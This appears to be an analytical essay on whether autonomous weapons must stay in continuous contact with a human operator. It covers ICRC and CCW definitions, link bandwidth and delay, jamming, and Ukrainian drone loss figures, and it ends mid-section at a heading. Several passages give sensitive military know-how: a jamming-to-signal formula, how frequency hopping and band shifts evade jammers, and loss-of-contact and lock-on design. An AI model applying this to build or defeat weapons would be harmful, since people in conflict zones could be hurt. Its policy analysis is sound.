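# Continuous communication with autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

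## Autonomous weapons, communication links and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have argued for more than a decade, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, over how people can keep control of such weapons. One proposal is continuous communication, in which the weapon stays in contact with a person for as long as it is active, and that person watches what it does and can stop it.

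A hypothetical case shows what the proposal offers and how it can fail. A crew launches a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The crew has set it to attack an air-defence radar, which it recognises by the pattern of the radar's emissions. The munition sends back video by radio for twenty minutes, then detects a matching signal and starts to dive. The operator sees a bus parked beside the antenna and sends a command to break off, and the munition climbs away. Then the radio connection fails, perhaps because of a ridge or enemy jamming. The munition still has fuel and its instructions, and five minutes later it picks up the same signal and dives again. The bus is still there, but no command can reach the munition. The weapon worked the same way on both passes, and the only difference was whether a person could see the bus and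 intervene.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by how the target is chosen. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or a radio signal, and it strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", the general description that triggers an attack. Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, a discussion paper for the British non-profit Article 36, describes the same process as a sequence in which sensors produce data, analysis of the data determines an action, and force follows, with no human engagement along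 the way.

The crew in the example therefore chose a target description and an area where something matching it might turn up, but did not choose to hit that radar at that minute. This is why, as the ICRC points out, users of an autonomous weapon do not know beforehand which person or object it will hit, or the exact time and place of the strike.

A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without using artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, as do some loitering munitions and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The US Department of Defense uses much the same definition, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes is based on the human operator's role rather than the weapon's technical sophistication.

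A newer definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts under the treaty has discussed autonomous weapons for years and agreed on a description in September 2026. Aurel Sari examines the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the agreed text, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination counts as one if it "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, with deadly results, when no human operator intervenes.

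According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's Chair explained shortly before adoption that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that a system's intended purpose does not count. On that reading, radio contact with a person does not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous. The imagined munition was therefore an autonomous weapon during its first twenty minutes too, when the operator could stop it and did. The Chair also distinguished between attackers selecting a particular formation themselves and attackers selecting only a class of targets for the weapon to choose from, which leaves the weapon autonomous.

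Sari worries about the phrase "operating together", which is looser than the "functionally integrated combination" in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025. The earlier wording suggests parts that the weapon needs in order to work. "Operating together" could cover a whole network, in which one sensor finds a candidate target, a computer elsewhere checks it and another machine fires, with these roles changing from one attack to the next. Whatever lawyers make of that, the word "contact" can mislead, because a weapon can exchange data constantly with a dozen machines while having no link to a human being.

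A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, even where the airframe is the same, because its pilot picks the target and gives the order to fire over the radio. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) places armed drones under "shared control", meaning that the aircraft may fly and navigate by itself while a person directly controls the targeting. Autonomous navigation does not make a weapon autonomous in the ICRC's sense, and neither does the ability to lock on to a target that someone has already defined. If the connection fails, the drone does not strike because nobody can order it to, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no order.

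The ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade might be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Outsiders also cannot easily tell the two apart. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

### The person's role during an attack

Discussions of these weapons usually sort them by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

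A person "in the loop" approves each strike. Some countries have sentry guns along their borders that detect and select human targets on their own. According to the ICRC in 2019, these guns could not fire until someone had verified the target and authorised the shot. By the definitions above, a weapon in this mode is not attacking autonomously.

A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that attacks by itself unless that person steps in. Many ships' crews operate their defensive guns this way against incoming missiles. When people are "out of the loop", nobody takes part between activation and strike. A buried mine works like this, and so did the munition once its radio had failed.

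These arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only if that person approves, while a weapon with a person on the loop attacks unless that person intervenes. Losing the communication link therefore stops a weapon that needs approval from attacking but leaves a supervised weapon free to attack, unless its designers have provided otherwise.

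Autonomous weapons and systems that only advise an operator are both common. The ICRC's 2019 report cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, while 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise an operator, who then decided. The proportions may well have changed since.

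### Link, monitoring and the power to stop

"Staying in contact" with a weapon can refer to having a link to it, monitoring it or being able to stop it. The *link* is the channel, by radio, satellite, cable or sound, that carries data from the weapon and commands to it. *Monitoring* is a person's observation of the weapon and its target area while the weapon is active. The *power to stop* the weapon is the ability to make it break off an attack or shut down, and neither a link nor monitoring includes it.

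A communication link, human monitoring and the ability to intervene do not always occur together. A munition may report its position to a headquarters where nobody is looking at the screen, so there is a link but no monitoring. An operator may watch through a scout drone as the munition approaches its target, but be unable to stop it because it accepts no commands after launch. Someone who has an abort button but no information about the situation can stop the munition, but has no basis for deciding when to do so. The crew of a ship's gun can switch it off at a console without any radio link.

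*Supervisory control* means monitoring a weapon while being able to intervene and deactivate it. The phrase "human on the loop" describes this arrangement, which is what supporters of continuous communication are really asking for. Supervisory control of a weapon that has flown over the horizon requires a communication link, but a link alone is not enough.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

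People usually judge these arrangements by the standard of "meaningful human control". Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and called for such control "over individual attacks". The fullest early statement of the standard is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for the diplomats who met in Geneva in April 2016. It derives the requirement from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The other is that a person who simply presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising substantive control.

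The remark about the button is the one relevant to communication, because a working link can let an operator press the button but may not give the operator the necessary awareness.

Roff and Moyes deliberately left much of the standard's content open. The word "meaningful", they write, mainly signals that the concept still needs a collective definition, and an open concept gives states something to negotiate about. Major questions remain unsettled, including whether the control is over a single attack, the technology, or the wider situation in which someone uses it, and how far away the person may be in distance or time. It is also unsettled whether designers can build some of the control into the machine beforehand, and whether present military practice, with all its limits, should set the norm. Roff and Moyes expect the answers to be political in the end, because parties will prefer wording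 that suits their interests.

The early advocates of meaningful human control list what tends to increase it: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the context; timely action by a person, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. The list does not include constant contact. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the weapon and the setting, and where a system runs faster than people can react, another machine or process may intervene instead. These advocates therefore did not treat meaningful human control as the same thing as an unbroken link, and anyone who does needs to argue for it.

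Governments have tended to use terms other than "meaningful human control". *'A moral red line'?*, a report by Rabechault and Zamora for the news agency AFP, quotes the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement" and the French phrase "appropriate control", while drafts by the CCW expert group used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) fears that the broader idea "risks being downplayed" as the talks narrow to compliance with existing law. The dispute will continue for some time, since the CCW conference of November 2026 gave states another two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

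### What supervision requires

The ICRC's 2019 report is more definite. It grew out of a meeting with independent experts in robotics and artificial intelligence, and it leans on experience with civilian machines. For supervisory control to be effective, it says, the operator needs:

- continuous awareness of the situation;
- enough time to intervene;
- a means of intervening, which for a remotely operating system is "a permanent communication link" and otherwise may be direct physical controls.

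In the imagined case, the operator had to see the bus, see it early enough in the dive, and get a command through. All three conditions depend on the link, because it carries both the picture and the command, and any delay on it reduces the time available. But even an excellent link does not guarantee the first two. A camera can show a bus without showing whether anyone is inside, and a dive can end before a person has time to decide. Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

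The ICRC adds that a supervisor has to know roughly what the machine will do next to judge when to step in, and that this requires a fairly predictable environment. Most battlefields are not that predictable.

The ICRC does not regard supervision as a solution even when all three conditions are met. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias), and some shift moral responsibility onto the system. Human-supervised air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems. The ICRC presents this as a problem of too little time to intervene, not of lost communication. Stopping a weapon can also cause harm, because an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air and a munition that breaks off its dive still has to come down somewhere.

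### Possible, necessary, sufficient

Arguments about constant contact often run together three questions that have separate answers.

According to both ICRC papers, a human operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. But the 2019 report adds that most of these weapons protect ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, that militaries mostly switch on the autonomous modes for limited periods, and that the great majority of the systems do not move about. Supervising a gun on one's own deck is fairly easy, and it is poor evidence that an operator could stay in constant contact with a munition far behind enemy lines, where the other side is doing its best to cut the connection.

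The ICRC seems to have shifted its position on whether human control requires contact with the weapon. In 2019 it called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements". In a later paper, the ICRC still wants weapons to allow all of this, but it provides that those that do not must carry an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a self-deactivation feature as a backup. Türkiye went further at the expert group's September session, stating for the record that the agreed text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. If tight limits on place, duration and type of target, set before launch, can provide enough control, contact becomes an additional safeguard and may not be a condition of control.

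Continuous communication with an autonomous weapon may not be sufficient for meaningful human control, because the operator may still have too little time, too little information about the situation or too much trust in the machine.

Whether a weapon can stay in contact with its operator is a separate question from whether it must, so people can agree on the first and still draw opposite conclusions about policy. Two officials may both accept that an enemy will jam the link. If one thinks contact is unnecessary, he will conclude that a rule requiring it would be foolish, while a colleague who thinks it is necessary will conclude that nobody should field a weapon that will lose it. More evidence about jamming will not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about whether contact is necessary.

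The proposal also seems paradoxical, because it would require militaries to keep constant contact with weapons built to work without a communication link. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because communication fails in war, and a weapon that can find its own target keeps working when nobody can reach it.

Requiring continuous communication defeats the purpose of some autonomous weapons but not others. Ships' guns fire automatically because missiles arrive faster than people can react, and they can still do so with a crew at the console. Roff and Moyes mention planners who hope for lower costs or fewer military casualties, neither of which requires the weapon to be out of contact. Civilian engineers often use supervisory control where communication is bad, in outer space or deep under the sea, because the delay rules out steering the machine directly. A link too slow for steering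 may still be good enough for a command to stop, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, but weapons are meant to have irreversible effects.

Militaries want some autonomous weapons mainly because they can attack where operators cannot communicate with them. Requiring constant contact would come close to banning that use, and some supporters of the requirement would probably be content with that result.

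## What a communication link carries and why it fails in war

A rule requiring contact with an autonomous weapon has to specify what the link must carry. A stop command, a status report and a live picture of the target area all count as contact, but they place very different demands on the link.

### Three grades of contact

A stop command needs only a few hundred bits to identify the weapon, give the order and include a code that proves the order is genuine. Status reports with the weapon's position, speed, fuel and any target it has detected take perhaps 2,000 bits per second if the weapon sends one every second. Live video of modest quality takes around 2 million bits per second. These are round figures and engineers could improve on each of them, but video would still need hundreds of times more capacity than commands and status reports. The cable of a modern attack drone carries the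 same kinds of traffic, which Forces News lists as control commands, telemetry (status data) and high-resolution video.

Judgement depends mostly on the video. In the earlier example of the munition and the bus, a status report would have shown the same matching radar signal on both passes, and only the video showed the bus.

Video is also the first thing lost as a link weakens. A receiver needs a certain amount of energy per bit to distinguish a one from a zero, and a transmitter of fixed power puts less energy into each bit when it sends more bits per second. Sending 200 bits in a second instead of 2 million gives each bit 10,000 times the energy. Radio power in open space falls with the square of the distance, so the 200-bit message could in principle travel 100 times as far as the video. A crew can also repeat a stop command until it gets through, but video that arrives ten seconds late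 is no longer live.

### Delay, distance and terrain

Radio waves travel at the speed of light and cross 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second, so distance adds no noticeable delay to a direct radio link. It can add one to a link through a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 km. A signal travels nearly 71,600 km up to the satellite and back down, which takes about 0.24 seconds. The operator needs one such trip to see something and another to respond, so at least 0.48 seconds pass even if the person reacts instantly. A munition diving at 300 km/h covers 40 metres in that time. Satellites in low orbit mostly avoid this delay. From a height of 550 km, the trip up and down takes less than four thousandths of a second, although the route through ground stations adds to that.

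A half-second delay matters more to a pilot steering a weapon than to a person supervising an autonomous one. Most of the evidence on how links perform in war comes from first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video goggles, usually straight into the target. These drones are remotely piloted, so they are not autonomous weapons. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that their pilots need "extremely low latency connections", meaning almost no delay.

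Terrain causes more trouble than distance. The radio signals that carry video travel in roughly straight lines, so the ground eventually blocks them. Over perfectly smooth ground, two antennas at heights of h₁ and h₂ metres have a line of sight up to about 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. An operator with an antenna 4 metres up can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 43 km away. When the drone descends to 1 metre, that distance shrinks to about 11 km, and hills, trees and buildings shorten it further.

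Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months with an FPV team in the Donbas. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that his drones began to lose their connection as they neared the ground, with the operator up to 10 km away, and could not attack at all if a tall building or hill stood between drone and operator. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there after the signal was lost. Low flight at the end of an attack can thus break the connection when a supervisor would want a last look at the target.

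Armies can extend radio links over terrain and other obstacles by putting a relay in the air. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian forces hover drones at altitude for this purpose. One interviewee said that better antennas and signal boosters had increased a commercial drone's range from 3 km to 15 km, "if we are lucky" and nobody is jamming. Some drones carry SIM cards and use the mobile phone network. But the enemy can shoot down a relay drone, and a weapon that relies on the phone network needs coverage where it is going.

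Weapons also have to share the available frequencies. Jajcay writes that in busy parts of the front, as many as a dozen drone teams competed for a handful of channels, and a team could wait half an hour for one to become free. If two drones flew on the same channel, one or both usually crashed. His drones used analogue radios, which use the spectrum less efficiently than digital ones. Even with digital radios, a hundred weapons sending live video need a hundred times the capacity of one, so a large attack may be unable to meet a communication requirement that a small unit can.

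### Contact under water

Navies use sound to communicate underwater because sea water absorbs ordinary radio signals almost immediately. Very low frequency radio can reach some way below the surface, but it needs enormous transmitters on shore, carries only slow text and gives the submerged vessel no practical way to answer.

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes about 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km. A report from the weapon and a command in reply together take 13.3 seconds. A torpedo moving at 50 knots covers about 340 metres in that time.

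Capacity is an even bigger obstacle. Water absorbs high-pitched sound faster than low-pitched sound, which leaves only a narrow range of usable frequencies at a distance, and echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal. An acoustic link over several kilometres might carry a few thousand bits per second in good conditions. At 5,000 bits per second, a small image of 20 kilobytes takes 32 seconds to send, plus 6.7 seconds to travel through the water. Such a link can't carry live video. A stop command can get through, but late and unreliably. Transmitting sound also reveals the sender's position.

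Continuous contact with a free-swimming submerged weapon is therefore mostly impractical, even if no enemy interferes. The weapon could come up periodically to use radio, but contact would then be intermittent. The main exception is a cable. Many heavy torpedoes unspool a thin wire behind them, which lets the submarine's crew steer or stop them until the wire breaks or runs out.

### How a jammer overpowers an operator

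A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is using. Whether a command survives depends on how strong the noise is compared with the command when both reach the weapon. In open space, the power that arrives is proportional to the transmitter's power and to its antenna's gain, a measure of how well the antenna concentrates power in one direction. It is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Dividing the jammer's result by the operator's gives the ratio of jamming to signal:

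J/S = (Pj·Gj / Pt·Gt) · (dt/dj)²

Pj and Gj are the jammer's power and antenna gain, and dj is its distance from the weapon. Pt, Gt and dt are the same quantities for the operator's transmitter. The formula assumes that nothing blocks either signal, that both use the same channel and that the weapon's antenna receives equally well from both directions.

Suppose the operator and the jammer have equal power and identical antennas, but the operator is 10 km from the weapon and the jammer is 1 km away. The first factor is then 1 and the second is 10², so the noise reaches the weapon 100 times as strong as the command, and the operator would need 100 times the jammer's power to match it.

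The ratio gets worse as the weapon flies towards a defended target. If the jammer stands beside the target, 11 km from the operator, the two signals are equally strong when the weapon is halfway there. The ratio reaches 100 with 1 km to go and 441 with 500 metres left. A small jammer on a vehicle can therefore defeat a much more powerful transmitter by being closer. Russian forces have begun to use the same advantage in the air. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with EW systems to jam Ukrainian defenses*, they have put jammers on long-range attack drones to disrupt Ukrainian interceptors.

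Operators can defend against jamming. If a radio hops unpredictably among 100 channels, a jammer that cannot follow has to spread its power over all 100, and the ratio in the example falls from 100 back to 1. Sending the message more slowly also helps. Spreading a 200-bit command over the capacity that would otherwise carry 2 million bits of video gives it a 10,000-fold advantage, more than enough to overcome a ratio of 100. A stop command can therefore survive jamming that wipes out video on the same channel, if the radio is designed for it. The drones that Jajcay flew used unencrypted analogue signals and had no such protection. Molloy reports that by mid-2026 digital links with frequency hopping were replacing analogue ones.

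Drone makers also move to frequencies that the other side's jammers do not cover. In 2023, FPV drones mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy found that by 2025 their range had widened, starting somewhere between 300 and 400 megahertz and reaching 1,200, and that the front had too few jammers to cover all of it. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) reports that Ukrainian firms were turning to modems that work on several bands because jamming had made older equipment inadequate.

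A jammer near the target can change the usual order in which contact is lost, cutting off commands while video still gets through. The weapon receives commands near the jammer, where jamming is strong, while the operator receives video far from it. In the example, the weapon's transmitter is 10 km from the operator and the jammer is 11 km away, so the ratio at the operator's receiver is only about 0.83. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) reproduces footage from a Russian drone under jamming. An on-screen warning shows that the drone has lost remote control, but somebody was evidently still receiving the picture. An operator in that position can monitor the attack but has lost supervisory control of it.

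### What drone losses in Ukraine show

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of them. About 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least another 3 per cent because of interference from other drones. In 43 per cent, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. These figures leave out missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. When he includes those missions, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent.

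This record covers one team in one of the most heavily contested sectors, and Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. He also thinks the jamming figure could have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly operating. But he does explain what he counted, and most published figures come with no such explanation.

The Ukrainian military's claims are much higher. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), the 7th Air Assault Corps claims to suppress "up to 95%" of Russian drones. The corps published the figure on the professional holiday of Ukraine's electronic warfare specialists and did not explain how it was calculated. Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems* quotes a Ground Forces claim that also has no stated method. "Neutralized" may include drones that went astray because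 jamming blocked their satellite navigation rather than their link to an operator.

Figures from 2026 do not separate jamming from other causes of drone failure. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) puts the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 per cent, based on what it calls fragmentary Ukrainian data. The other drones fail for reasons that include bad weather, faults, gunfire and pilot error as well as jamming. In the article's model, an FPV drone's chance of disabling an armoured vehicle falls from 50 to 19 per cent when the vehicle has protective screens and the enemy has both jammers and guns. The model's inputs are the author's estimates, and it treats jamming and gunfire as a single factor.

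Other counts from 2026 have the same problem. According to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), the Ukrainian Air Force reported shooting down or suppressing 1,473 of 1,567 drones in a Russian attack in mid-May, but there is no separate total for suppressed drones. In The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026), the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who has a commercial interest in the comparison, claims that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80 per cent of the time and Russian ones only 25 per cent.

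Jajcay's 31 per cent is probably the best available estimate for simple radio-controlled drones in 2024 and 2025, but it is an average, and the losses were not spread evenly. He found that flying became "effectively impossible" when jammers were on, and that drones got through at other times. Neither side can jam everywhere all the time, because jamming also disrupts the side that uses it. Watling found that Ukrainian units had to coordinate their jammers with their own radios, sometimes down to a single platoon. A supervisor may therefore lose contact with every weapon in an area at once, and that area will often be the one around the target.

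The figures do not transfer directly to autonomous weapons. An FPV drone needs constant steering, so even a short interruption can crash it, while a supervised autonomous weapon could lose contact for a few seconds and recover. But a crash ends the attack and shows the crew that the link has failed, whereas an autonomous weapon may continue its attack after losing contact.

### Contact by cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming because they don't use radio. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds as it flies, and commands and video travel along the fibre as light. Molloy dates the first documented sighting of a Russian one to March 2024. They appeared in large numbers that August, during the fighting in Russia's Kursk region, according to Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*.

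A fibre-optic cable can carry live video from places where radio fails. Molloy's interviewees said that fibre-optic drones can fly along hallways and down into basements. A pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) said the drones could film from half a metre above the ground. He compared them with fixed-wing reconnaissance drones, which usually film from 500 or 600 metres and show far less detail.

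Fibre-optic drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 km in January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), although some crews flew them much further. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) cites recorded cases of cables as long as 50 km and notes that Hezbollah has begun to adopt the drones. Molloy mentions reports that Russian forces are extending the range to 65 km.

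The cable also causes problems. A longer fibre needs a heavier spool, and the spools in the drones that Ukrainska Pravda describes already weigh more than a kilogram. A Ukrainian radio specialist cited by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) expected that adding a cable to one Russian drone would reduce its warhead and range. The fibre can snag on trees, and pilots who slow down to avoid this make their drones easier to shoot down. Soldiers in Kursk brought some down with shotguns. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* also lists sensitivity to extreme weather. Ukrainian crews complain of defective spools, and one commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out not to work.

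Price has also become a serious constraint. In 2025, Jajcay put the cost of a fibre-optic drone with 10 km of cable at about twice that of a similar radio-controlled one. The price of a 50 km spool then rose from around $300 to around $2,500, according to Kyiv Independent, while an entire radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China. Perhaps partly for these reasons, fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones on the front in January 2026, according to an estimate a Ukrainian military analyst gave Ukrainska Pravda.

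Jajcay explains that a drone on a fibre-optic cable cannot easily double back or circle a target, because it may tangle the line. Loitering munitions are defined by circling, so a cable is a poor fit for the weapon in the earlier example. As a partial substitute, crews land the drone beside a road, watch through its camera for hours and take off when a vehicle appears. The pilot stays in contact the whole time, but the drone has to wait in one place.

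Autonomy is therefore not the only answer to jamming. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* lists greater autonomy among Ukraine's ways of avoiding Russian jamming. Many drones can now finish an attack by themselves after the link fails. But the pilots Watling studied did not prefer this when they had a choice. One experienced commander said his pilots would never use automatic lock-on if they could keep the video feed, because lock-on caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. Watling found lock-on more useful against targets with a regular outline, such as air-defence systems and antennas.

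The commander's preference was based on hitting the target, not on law or ethics. It also reflects the software of 2025 and could weaken if target recognition improves. For now, it means that keeping a person in contact does not always make an army less effective. The harder cases are when a cable is too short, too expensive or too likely to snag.

### Where continuous contact is realistic

No radio link is literally continuous. Data arrives in bursts, and signals fade and return. A drone flying at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres during a one-second gap, so a workable rule would have to state the longest gap it allows and the quality of contact that must resume by then.

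The ICRC found that most existing autonomous weapons stay in one place. Such weapons can meet even a strict rule because their crews can use wired controls, which an enemy cannot jam. Drones can keep similar contact by cable within roughly 15 to 25 km, if the ground is fairly open and the route fairly direct.

Operators can also stay in contact with weapons at long range. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that some Russian long-range attack drones now have cameras and modems that let operators redirect them in flight. Ukrainian forces use the Starlink satellite network, which an analyst quoted by Kyiv Independent called "almost impossible to jam". Russian forces lost their access to Starlink, which shows that this kind of contact depends on the supplier's consent.

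Armies most want to use loitering munitions low over hostile ground among capable jammers, where continuous video is not a realistic requirement for a radio-controlled weapon. A robust stop command is more plausible there, though a hill can still block it, and the operator would need video from another source, such as a scout drone overhead. Neither continuous video nor a robust stop command is realistic for submerged weapons without a wire.

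Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, assume that future command systems will have to keep working when communications are disrupted.

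## What a weapon does when contact is lost

Every weapon that depends on a communication link needs a loss-of-contact rule, which sets what the weapon may do from the time the link fails until contact returns. Somebody has to write this rule before launch because it can't be sent once the link has failed. In the earlier example, the munition dived at the radar a second time because its software had no instruction to stop if it lost contact with its operator.

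### Detecting that contact has failed

Engineers commonly detect lost contact with a regular signal called a heartbeat. The control station sends a short message, for example every second, and each message resets a timer on the weapon. If the timer reaches a set limit, the software treats contact as lost and applies the rule for that case.

The time limit on lost contact is a compromise between reducing unsupervised flight and tolerating brief signal losses. A munition flying at 150 km/h covers about 42 metres per second, so a ten-second limit lets it travel about 420 metres unsupervised before the rule takes effect. A one-second limit cuts that to about 42 metres, but then every brief signal fade behind a line of trees triggers the rule.

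A heartbeat shows only that commands can reach the weapon. The video link back to the operator can fail separately, and a console that sends the heartbeat automatically will keep sending it after the operator has left the room. In either case, the rule for lost contact doesn't take effect, even though the operator is no longer monitoring the weapon. Designers can address both problems by making the console stop the heartbeat when the video freezes and require the operator to press a key at intervals, as drivers of some trains must.

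### The possible rules

The weapon can *return* to its crew, as many consumer drones do when they lose their signal. It does not attack on the way, so people keep control over the use of force even though they have lost control of the aircraft. Returning is often difficult in war because the weapon needs enough fuel and a way to navigate, and an enemy who jams the link may be jamming satellite navigation too. An enemy could also find the crew by following the weapon back.

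A weapon that loses contact can *wait*, by circling or landing, until contact resumes. Waiting keeps a human decision possible, but only while the fuel or battery lasts. A munition with 40 minutes of fuel that loses contact after 30 minutes can wait for 10 more, and then needs another rule for what to do.

A weapon that loses contact can *self-destruct*. The ICRC wants weapons to be able to do this where people cannot supervise them. If the mechanism works, the weapon cannot attack later, and no live warhead is left for a child or an enemy engineer to find. But software determines where the weapon explodes or its wreckage lands, unless the crew has marked safe areas in advance. Self-destruction is also the rule that most disadvantages the user, because an enemy can then destroy the weapon just by jamming it.

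If a weapon is set to return, wait or self-destruct when it loses contact, it will not attack until contact is restored, if at all. Under any of these rules, a supervised weapon attacks only while a person is able to intervene.

A more permissive rule lets the weapon *finish an attack that a person has already approved* but not start a new one. A person still chooses the target, but cannot reconsider once the link is lost. If the operator in the example had approved the attack on the radar, and the link had failed before the operator noticed the bus, the munition would have hit the radar with the bus beside it.

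Finally, the weapon can *continue searching and attacking*. The only remaining human control is what people set before launch, such as the target profile and the limits on time and area. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, would allow limited autonomous responses where communication is impossible, but only under strict conditions programmed in advance. How much control that leaves depends on what "strict" means, since the conditions could restrict attacks to a single known radar site or only to a whole province.

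Designers can combine these rules. A munition might wait ten minutes, then fly home if it has enough fuel or destroy itself over an empty field if it doesn't. Designers also have to set a point in the dive after which no rule applies, because a munition half a second from impact can't avoid hitting what is in front of it.

### Harpy and Harop

The Israeli Harpy operates out of contact from the start. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes Shelby Smith's 2019 description of a newer model, the Harpy NG. People designate an area, and the munition stays over it for up to nine hours and strikes radars that match its parameters. Smith suggests that the limits on range may offer "an element of control without the need for human monitoring".

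Smith writes that only Israel employed loitering munitions at the time, although Azerbaijan had used Israeli ones in 2016, so the account calls for some caution. But its description of how the Harpy works is the usual one.

A crew that launches a Harpy at nine in the morning may cause a strike at six in the evening. By then the decision to launch may no longer be valid, because the radar has moved or a convoy of refugees has stopped next to it. Hunting radars by their emissions is fairly safe, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But the munition can recognise the signal correctly and still have no information about who is standing beside the antenna.

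The Harop, a related munition also made by Israel Aerospace Industries, adds a camera and a two-way data link. An operator watches the video, chooses a target, and can break off the dive and send the munition back to circling. In the example, nobody could have stopped a Harpy on either pass, but a Harop operator could have saved the bus, at least on the first pass.

According to some public descriptions, the Harop can also home in on radar signals by itself. If so, what it does after losing contact depends on whether its rules allow it to attack without an operator. If they forbid this, a Harop that loses its link endangers only people beneath it when it comes down. If they allow radar homing, it can attack radars without an operator, as the Harpy does. An inspector could not tell which rule applies by looking at the aircraft. A treaty that permitted weapons with an operator link and banned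 those without one would therefore allow the Harop but leave open what it may do when jammed.

### Finishing the attack in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers have adopted a version of the rule that lets a weapon finish an approved attack. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked patch of the image and steers to keep it in the centre. If terrain or jamming cuts the link during the last few hundred metres, the drone continues towards the marked object.

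A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 100 km/h spends 18 seconds without supervision before it reaches its target. In that time a soldier can surrender or a civilian car can pull up, and the pilot may not see it happen.

#### How often it works

A proper success rate for this technique would count only attacks in which the link failed after the pilot had locked on. Jajcay's statistics from the Donbas do not separate out these attacks, but they put an upper limit on what the technique could have added in his unit. His team hit the intended target in 43 per cent of sorties and lost 31 per cent to enemy jamming. If autonomous guidance had enabled every jammed drone to hit its target, the success rate would have been 74 per cent.

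The real gain would have been smaller, since jamming often begins before the pilot has found anything to lock on to. If pilots had locked on in half of the jammed sorties and half of those drones had hit, the total would have risen from 43 to about 51 per cent. This example is only illustrative, but it shows that more than the final approach would have to improve for a claim of 80 or 90 per cent under similar conditions to be true.

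Lock-on software can also do worse than a pilot who still has a video feed, as the commander in Watling's study complained. It may be worth having anyway, because a weapon that loses its link might otherwise crash.

#### When the choice stops being human

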